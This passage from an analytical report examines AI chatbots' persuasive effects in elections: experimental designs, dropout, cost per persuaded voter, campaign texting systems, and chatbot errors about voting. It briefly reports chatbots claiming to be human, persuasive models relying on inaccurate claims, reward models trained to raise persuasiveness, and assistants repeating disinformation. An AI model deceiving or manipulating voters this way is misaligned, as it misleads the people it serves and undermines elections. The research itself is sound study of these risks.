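The existing results give a rough idea of what might happen if both sides reached the same voter. Suppose she talks to an AI on one side and an elite debater on the other, and the effects add up. The AI moves her 12.9 pp one way and the debater moves her 8.3 pp the other, for a net shift of 4.6 pp. If both sides use equally persuasive AI, the average net shift is zero. Under these assumptions, the difference between the two persuaders' effects would matter more to a campaign than either one's effect against a neutral chat.

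But effects may not add up, because an opponent can attack the other side's claims. Participants in the expert study could hardly tell false claims from true ones, but a well-informed opponent could point out the false ones. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, an immediate rebuttal of the first model's false claims more than undid its effect. A counter-message probably can't do much more than that, but the result suggests that making many inaccurate claims may work much less well in a real contest than in a one-sided experiment.

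The election experiments included models arguing for both sides, but each participant talked to only one of them. A better test would have each participant talk to two opposing models in random order, and would add a version in which each model can read and answer the other's arguments. Without such a test, the one-sided effects are best treated as estimates of how much a model can persuade people when no opponent responds.

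In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) accepts that the effects in paid experiments are real, but considers persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention harder. The experiments guarantee attention by design, so this is an objection to forecasts based on them rather than to the measured effects.

### What the control group removes

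What a persuasive effect means depends on what the comparison group did. The table shows four comparisons that researchers have used.

| Comparison | Where researchers used it | What could still add to the result besides the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The same people before and after | Conspiracy experiments | Second thoughts, repeated questions, time spent chatting |
| People who only answer the questions | The 2024 experiment with written messages | Time spent reading anything at all |
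| People who chat about a non-political topic | Most controls in the Levers study, all in the expert study | Thinking and talking about the issue, politeness towards the persuader |
| People who talk to an opposing persuader | Election experiments | Little that both groups share, but the gap combines two attempts at persuasion |

A non-political chat is a better control than no chat, because if a pleasant conversation puts people in an agreeable mood, it should do so in both groups. The improvement is probably small, since people who chatted about something else in the earlier conspiracy experiments hardly changed their beliefs. But without it, the researchers would have to argue against mood as an explanation for their results.

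A chat about dogs does not make people think about pensions, so some of the persuasive effect could come simply from spending ten minutes on the subject, as the neutral model in *The AI's Poker Face* suggests.

This matters less for the Levers study, whose participants discussed hundreds of positions, some left-leaning and some right-leaning. If thinking about politics made people somewhat more left-wing, they would agree more with the left-leaning positions and less with the right-leaning ones, so much of the shift would cancel out in the average. The expert study used only ten fixed positions, so the shift is less certain to cancel out there. But the people who talked to a human also spent their time on the same issue, so the AI's lead over humans does not depend on this shift. The best control for measuring absolute effects would be a conversation about the same issue with a model told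 to stay neutral.

### People who leave before the end

When participants leave without giving a final answer, the randomly assigned groups can become unbalanced. The share who left was somewhat higher in the expert study (5.0% in Study 1, 4.3% in Study 2, 4.9% in Study 3 and 3.5% in Study 4) than in the Levers study (1.7 to 3.5%). Participants who ended the conversation early but still answered the questions do not count as missing, so a dull persuader cannot improve its result by making these people quit the conversation.

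Hackenburg and colleagues filled in, or imputed, the missing answers in the Levers study by assuming that everyone who left had kept their starting attitude. When about 3% of people are missing, this reduces the estimated effect by about 3%.

The assumption might be too generous, since some people may leave because the chatbot has annoyed them into disagreeing more. But a little arithmetic shows how little so few people can change. If 3% of the treated group are missing and the rest moved by 9.4 points, the average for the whole group is

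0.97 × 9.4 + 0.03 × *x*,

where *x* is the average movement of those who left. To bring this down to zero, *x* would have to be about −304 points, which is impossible on a scale of 100. Small differences are less secure. The gain from personalization was only 0.43 pp, and 3% of people could produce a difference of that size if they differed from the others by about 14 points and all came from one of the two groups. The researchers' imputation would not detect every pattern of this kind.

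To deal with the uneven losses in the expert study, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, the smallest and largest differences compatible with such losses. In an invented example, 970 of 1,000 people finish with the AI and 950 of 1,000 finish with a human. The AI group may contain 20 people who would have left a human persuader. Nobody knows who they are, so the researchers calculate the lower bound by removing the 20 people with the highest final agreement. If the 970 average 65 and those 20 average 99, the remaining 950 average 64.3, which reduces the AI's lead by 0.7 points. Removing the 20 people with the lowest agreement instead gives the upper bound.

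The AI stayed ahead in this test, which assumes that talking to a human can only make people more likely to leave, never less.

These percentages cover only participants whom the software had matched with a partner. People assigned to a human persuader waited longer and were less likely to get a match, because a persuader had to be free. Impatient participants might have given up at this stage. Hackenburg and colleagues report that neither the wait nor the missed matches altered the AI's advantage. Dropout is a minor problem for the immediate results and a larger one for the follow-up surveys, which about a third of participants did not answer.

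### How much can outsiders check?

Outsiders can reproduce the results from the published data and code, and Hackenburg and colleagues list where the expert study departed from its preregistered plans. But preregistration does not settle how to handle many planned comparisons. If researchers run 40 tests on effects that do not exist, about two will be significant at the usual 5% level.

A referee asked Lin and colleagues to adjust their results for more than 40 statistical models. In the expert study, the researchers did not adjust their main comparisons either, and treated each as a separate question. A strict correction for 40 tests requires a p-value below 0.00125, and the AI's leads over all the human groups meet that threshold, with p-values below 0.001. Borderline results would be less likely to survive a correction. One is the Levers study's unplanned finding that size matters less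 among commercial models, where the interval for the difference in slopes comes within 0.11 pp of zero.

Most of the conversations are unavailable. AISI's policy forbids sharing transcripts with third parties because they often contain personal data, and because transcripts paired with a measure of attitude change could be used to train persuasive models. The researchers released 24 example conversations out of 18,978 from the expert study, along with measures calculated from the rest.

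The second reason is serious, because in the Levers study a reward model trained on this kind of data made a small open model about 50% more persuasive. But the policy limits what independent researchers can verify. They can rerun the regressions, change the weights or treat missing answers differently, but they cannot recount the factual claims by another definition, check whether the models really used deep canvassing, or look for flattery and misleading selections of true facts. Claims about how AI persuades depend on reading the conversations for such features, which in most cases was done by another AI. Outside researchers can therefore check the finding that AI changes opinions much more easily than the explanation for it.

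Repeating an experiment can partly make up for this. When Lin and colleagues stopped their models from using facts in Canada and Poland, persuasion fell sharply, which supports the Levers result without relying on its transcripts. But the two teams overlap, so a repetition by unconnected researchers would be stronger evidence. AISI could also reduce the conflict by publishing only the models' side of a sample of conversations, with personal details and attitude scores removed. The sample would be of little use for training a reward model, but it would let others test how well the automated counts and accuracy scores work.

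## From survey shifts to votes

A campaign gains nothing from a shift on a survey scale unless somebody votes differently because of it. For that to happen, a voter has to receive an invitation to talk to the chatbot, reply, and stay long enough to read its arguments. The conversation has to change her choice between candidates, the change has to last until polling day, and she has to vote. Each step loses some of the people who got through the one before, so the gain is a product:

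votes gained = people reached × share who reply × share who finish × effect on vote choice × share of effect that lasts × turnout.

The opposing campaign's gain, calculated in the same way, then has to be subtracted.

### A worked example

Suppose a campaign texts a million American voters about a month before an election. All the figures in the table are assumptions, but most have some basis in the experiments or in what campaigns have reported.

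| Step | Assumption | Basis | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | 1,000,000 | Invented | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 5% | A vendor's estimate | 50,000 |
| Go on to a full conversation | 20% of those who reply | A vendor's estimate | 10,000 |
| Switch to the candidate because of it | 4 in 100 | About half the gap between opposing models in Canada and Poland | 400 |
| Keep that preference until polling day | 40% | GPT-4o after one month | 160 |
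| Vote | 65% | About a third of eligible Americans did not vote in 2024 | 104 |
| Opponent does the same with half as many texts | −52 votes | Invented | 52 |

The campaign gains 104 votes, or one for every 9,600 people it texted, but then loses half of them to its opponent, for a net gain of 52. If 650,000 of the million people vote, that is 0.008% of the votes cast.

Some of the assumptions are generous. In the American election experiment, half the gap in vote choice was about 1.3 in 100, and using that figure would reduce the 104 votes to 34. Campaign chatbots also send short texts, and in the expert study the AI's effect fell by about 30% when it was limited to human speed and message length.

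The table excludes the 9.4 pp effect from the Levers study because it measures agreement with a single policy. To convert it into votes, we would need to know how often people change candidates when they change their minds about one policy, which the study did not measure.

### Reach has more room to grow

The next table shows the votes gained per million people texted, before subtracting the opponent's gain. Two of the assumptions vary and the rest stay fixed.

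| Share who have a full conversation | 14% of effect lasts | 40% lasts | All of it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 10 | 26 |
| 1% | 36 | 104 | 260 |
| 10% | 364 | 1,040 | 2,600 |
| 50% | 1,820 | 5,200 | 13,000 |

Doubling either persistence or the share of people who have a conversation doubles the number of votes gained. But persistence can't exceed 100%, so a campaign with 40% persistence can gain at most two and a half times as many votes by making the effect last. If 1% of the people it texts have a conversation, it could in principle gain a hundred times as many by getting everyone to talk.

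A campaign can also improve persistence more easily than it can get ten times as many people to talk to a chatbot. It can hold its conversations in the last few days before the vote, so that little of the effect has time to fade, although it will then miss people who have already voted by post.

### What attention costs

In a 2025 preprint, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (the framework study), Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues tried to estimate what it costs to reach people. The paper later appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. It starts from the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Most persuasion experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to receive the message.

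The researchers first measured acceptance by randomly assigning 5,198 people in December 2024 to a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a three-minute video of a teacher, or an unrelated video. The conversation and the teacher's video both contained arguments for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. On a five-point scale, the conversation shifted people's views by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Half of the chatbots claimed to be human, which made no difference.

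In their second experiment, with 5,267 people, a newer Claude model again did no better than a video, this time a short campaign advertisement. The advertisements were ahead by 0.06 points on the five-point scale (p = 0.018).

The researchers tested how much it costs to get people to receive the message by buying ads on Meta that invited users to chat with the model. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. In a second round, they offered $1 to anyone who took part and got 102 conversations for about $264. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific.

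The cost per persuaded voter is then

cost of reaching one person / lasting effect per person reached.

The researchers assumed that the chatbot would have a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, or five more supporters of the policy for every 100 conversations. This was roughly its effect on support for lower fees at the five-week follow-up.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
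|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

These are the preprint's figures. Simon gives the range in the journal version as $48 to $75.

Running the model cost about five cents per conversation. The other 98% or so of the money went on getting people to talk to it, so cheaper models would hardly reduce the total cost.

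### Why the chatbot looks cheaper

The advertisement's effect in the table is a hundred times smaller than the chatbot's, although the two were about equally persuasive in the experiments. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's survey effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable ad before a YouTube video. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the 1% figure, arguing that real campaigns often have very small effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole survey effect would carry over.

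The next table applies the same discount to both.

| Share of survey effect that carries over | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 to $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 to $7,360 |

With equal discounts, the advertisement is about 50 to 70 times cheaper, so the chatbot's advantage comes entirely from discounting advertisements more. There is a case for doing so, because a person who replies to a chatbot has chosen to talk, while someone waiting for a video may not be watching the advertisement. But to stay below $100, the chatbot would have to keep between about half and three-quarters of its survey effect among real voters. At the experts' median discount for advertisements, the chatbot would cost more than the advertisement even if it kept its full survey effect.

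The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. They compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific engaged with it more willingly than people from Meta. They also counted a Meta conversation if the user had made a single statement, whereas the median participant in the experiments wrote four messages. The study refers to cost per vote, but the experiments measured a change of opinion about college fees. The $48 to $74 is better understood as the cost of changing one person's mind on one policy, if the effect is as large outside the experiments.

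The study also concludes that conventional campaigning is much easier to scale. This is clearly true compared with recruiting on Prolific, which has about 110,000 active American users and so could yield only about 5,500 changed minds. It is less clear for Meta, where 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. Extending this rate to 130 million American adults, the researchers estimate 57,000 changed minds. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertising would change 21,000 minds among 42 million viewers. On their assumptions, both methods persuade four or five of every 10,000 people who see the advertisement.

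### Newer models against advertisements

The comparison of persuasiveness is already out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four newer models on 12,988 people in August 2025. On college fees for undocumented immigrants, the models raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but this comparison is weaker because the video failed to play. The researchers instead used a result from the framework study, adjusted for differences between the two studies' participants.

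If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion as the immediate effect on opinions about college fees, the chatbot's cost would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49. But the researchers measured opinions only right after the conversation, so the extra persuasion may not last. Even a 50% larger effect would help a campaign much less than a tenfold increase in the number of people willing to talk to the chatbot.

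Chen and colleagues also tested the exact information prompt from the Levers study and found no overall benefit. The prompt reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and slightly increased the effect of the other three models. A campaign that copied the best instruction from AISI's experiments could therefore win fewer votes by using it with the wrong model.

### The record of ordinary campaigns

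Political scientists have tested conventional campaigning for decades, and their results are a useful check on forecasts about chatbots. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomized experiments with about 34,000 people on advertisements, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 1.25 points out of 100. The effect was similarly small across messages, sponsors and audiences.

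Those participants still watched the advertisement as part of a survey. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. In these experiments, campaigns contacted voters on the doorstep, by phone or by post. Kalla and Broockman concluded that the best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in a general election is zero. Contact well before polling day sometimes appeared to persuade people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had gone by the time people voted.

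This record is the main reason to doubt that survey results for chatbots will carry over to elections. In the expert study, the AI was nearly twice as persuasive as professional canvassers. If canvassing changes almost no votes in a general election, an AI nearly twice as persuasive may not change many either.

But Kalla and Broockman found exceptions to the average effect of zero. Campaign contact could persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters have less guidance from party labels. In the election experiments, chatbots also moved Americans much further on a little-known ballot measure than on Trump and Harris. If chatbots affect election results, they are most likely to do so in low-profile contests.

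### A chatbot in a Wisconsin court race

Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026 was a contest of this kind. Less than two months before the vote, most residents had not chosen a candidate, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). A group called Defend Our Courts saw this and hired Convos, a company that sells AI text conversations to campaigns, to contact voters it had identified as undecided. The messages invited people to ask a virtual assistant about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor.

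Defend Our Courts reported that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. Taylor's easy win doesn't show that the chatbot helped, because no one has reported a comparison with similar voters who received no texts. Even if every reply had led to a full conversation, with the worked example's effect of 4 in 100 and no fading, the chatbot would have added about 400 votes, far too few to explain a lopsided result in a statewide election.

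The numbers come from the group that ran the campaign, which had no obvious reason to understate the response. They are therefore more useful as a rough upper limit on how many people replied than as a sign of success.

### Text conversations in the midterms

Other campaigns used similar systems before the midterm elections of 3 November. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The company Convos advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question, and its chatbot answers within 30 seconds. It worked with ten campaigns in 2025, and by July 2026 it had about half of the 100 or more campaigns it wanted for the midterms.

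Vector Political, a competitor, told Javaid that 5 to 10% of people reply and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which implies that 0.5 to 2% of people have a long conversation. The company also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1%. By the end of October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported more than 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts.

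| Source of figure | Contacted | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework study, paid Meta invitation | 8,253 people | 73 conversations | 0.9% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 1.1 million people | 10,000 replies | 0.9% |
| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8 to 1.2% |
| CBS News | 3 million texts | 35,000 conversations | 1.2% |

The figures measure slightly different things. A reply can be a single word, one person may receive several texts, and the last two rows may overlap. But they are all near 1%, so the share in the worked example is realistic for this kind of contact.

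The conversations also differed from those in the experiments. Convos told Wisconsin Public Radio that its assistant relied only on material from Defend Our Courts, whereas the models in AISI's experiments could use any fact they had learned. The assistant introduced itself as a virtual assistant. Some campaigns mainly wanted to hear from voters. The systems record what voters care about and only sometimes try to change their minds. CBS News describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who is broadly against AI but used AI texts to make people feel heard.

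### Is attention the real obstacle?

Simon expects the difficulty of getting people's attention to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, and he thinks it is even harder to change a view they already hold. He thinks this will also limit beneficial uses, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories or persuading them to stop smoking.

Experience with political texting supports him. Stefanie Party, an Ohio voter who sometimes receives five political texts a day, told Javaid that they make her "super, super annoyed" and that she can't tell who is behind them. Jessica Alter, whose organization Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. In her view, AI is a poor way to revive a channel that people already hate. Cheap AI could make the problem worse, because if every campaign can afford thousands of simultaneous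 conversations, voters will receive more invitations and may ignore more of them.

Other researchers give more weight to what AI can do once people are listening. In a commentary quoted by Smithsonian magazine, Vargiu and Nai wrote that conversational AI could become "much more influential than conventional campaign media". Hackenburg and colleagues go further in the conclusion of the expert study, quoted by Clark, where they treat it as settled that AI can out-persuade people. For them, the open questions are how and where it will be used, and whose interests it will serve. This is compatible with Simon's argument, since the setting determines whether anyone is listening, and much therefore depends on how long attention remains scarce.

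### Three ways round it

Repeated contact might increase the number of votes gained. A Convos founder told Deseret News (2026) that everyone who receives a text can write back at any time for the rest of the campaign. A voter who does so several times might be persuaded further, or might still remember the arguments on polling day. But these voters were already willing to talk, and in the worked example, even if the effect on them persisted fully, the gain would rise only from 104 votes to 260.

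Campaigns could also try channels that are harder to ignore. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), a Republican operative predicts that AI agents will phone voters to persuade them. Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* describes a subtler method: supporters use AI to write personal messages to everyone in their address books, mentioning shared experiences and recent conversations. People are more likely to open a message from a friend than one from an unknown number, so this method would raise the first two factors in the chain. But a friend who learned that AI wrote the message might trust the next one less.

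Built-in contact would avoid the problem altogether. People who ask a general chatbot about an election have already given it their attention, and nobody has to pay to reach them. Pew found that 8% of American adults used chatbots for midterm information, eight times the share who had a conversation in the worked example. Suppose that a chatbot favoured one candidate and moved only 1 in 100 of these people, a quarter of the effect assumed for the campaign's chatbot. With the same persistence and turnout, the gain would be

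1,000,000 × 0.08 × 0.01 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 208 votes,

twice as many as the texting campaign won.

Some users ask chatbots for help that could affect their vote. Researchers at Yale had about 2,500 people in 35 states use one of four chatbots in October, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study"). All of them already used chatbots at least weekly, and 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. When users asked for a choice without giving their views, only Grok recommended candidates with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. After users shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

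A recommendation can change a vote without changing the voter's opinions, because she may learn from it which candidate agrees with her. The Yale researchers did not test whether the recommendations were accurate or favoured one party. If chatbots lean in opposite directions, part of their influence would cancel out across the electorate, as it does with opposing campaigns. The influence would be largest if most voters used the same chatbot, or if several chatbots leaned the same way.

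### Influencing the chatbot instead of the voter

Campaigns have begun to consider how to influence what chatbots tell people. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study of how voters use chatbots to learn about candidates, which included an analysis of Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign. The study estimated that chatbots receive 650,000 political questions a week. A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the study and an AI marketing company conducted it, so both may benefit if campaigns take the problem seriously. But if the estimate is even roughly right, general-purpose chatbots receive far more political questions in a week than Vector Political had conversations in half a year.

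Foreign governments could use the same route. In October, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP debunked a clip, probably altered with AI, in which a supposed former student accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual misconduct. The clip resembled earlier Russian disinformation. According to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation when the monitoring group NewsGuard asked about it. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the tools cited the fact-checks instead. People running such an operation don't need to attract users to their own chatbot, though their success may last only until the search results improve.

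A chatbot can also affect turnout, the last factor in the chain, without persuading anyone. A research project described in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) tested seven popular AI tools in October. It found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that errors in 5.9% of answers could make a voter miss a deadline or skip a required step. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may not have been active because the researchers partly used the developer interface. The researchers said a separate comparison with the ordinary web version gave similar results.

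People would lose their votes through such mistakes, but a candidate would benefit only if the mistakes affected one side's supporters more than the other's. NPR's report gives no indication that they did.

### Why a lack of evidence settles little

AISI found little evidence of anyone maliciously using conversational AI to persuade people at scale, and it still describes the real-world effects as uncertain. This is evidence against claims that chatbots are already swinging elections by several points, but much weaker evidence against smaller effects, or against larger ones in future.

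One reason is that campaigns have little incentive to reveal what they are doing. The companies that sell AI texting told Javaid that their clients do not want publicity, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how the public will react. Journalists and opponents can see a television advertisement, but only the two participants can see a text conversation. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), the Trump campaign publicly dismissed data-driven campaigning in 2016 while relying heavily on digital advertising and Cambridge Analytica. Outsiders learned this only later, and the same could happen with the most important uses of AI in 2026.

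The technology is also new. Convos began work in 2025, so the midterms were the first national campaign it could take part in. If few campaigns use a method and about 1% of the people they contact respond, it can't have much effect on the national result, even if it works very well on those who respond.

Effects of the size in the worked example would be almost impossible to find. For a randomized trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, each group needs roughly

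people per group = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / difference²,

where *p* is the share who vote for the candidate without the chatbot. Suppose that this is a third of the people contacted. A campaign that gains 104 votes from a million texts changes the share by about 0.01 percentage points, so a trial that randomly assigned who received a text would need about 330 million people in each group. There are not that many voters in the United States.

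Randomizing at a later step would make the task manageable. A company could wait until a voter replies, then randomly connect her either to the persuasive chatbot or to one that only answers practical questions about voting. Among people who have full conversations, the expected difference on polling day is about one percentage point, which would take around 33,000 people in each group to detect. Because the ballot is secret, the campaign would have to ask them afterwards how they voted, and many would not answer. The two groups would require almost twice the 35,000 conversations that CBS News reported, so several campaigns would probably have to pool their data.
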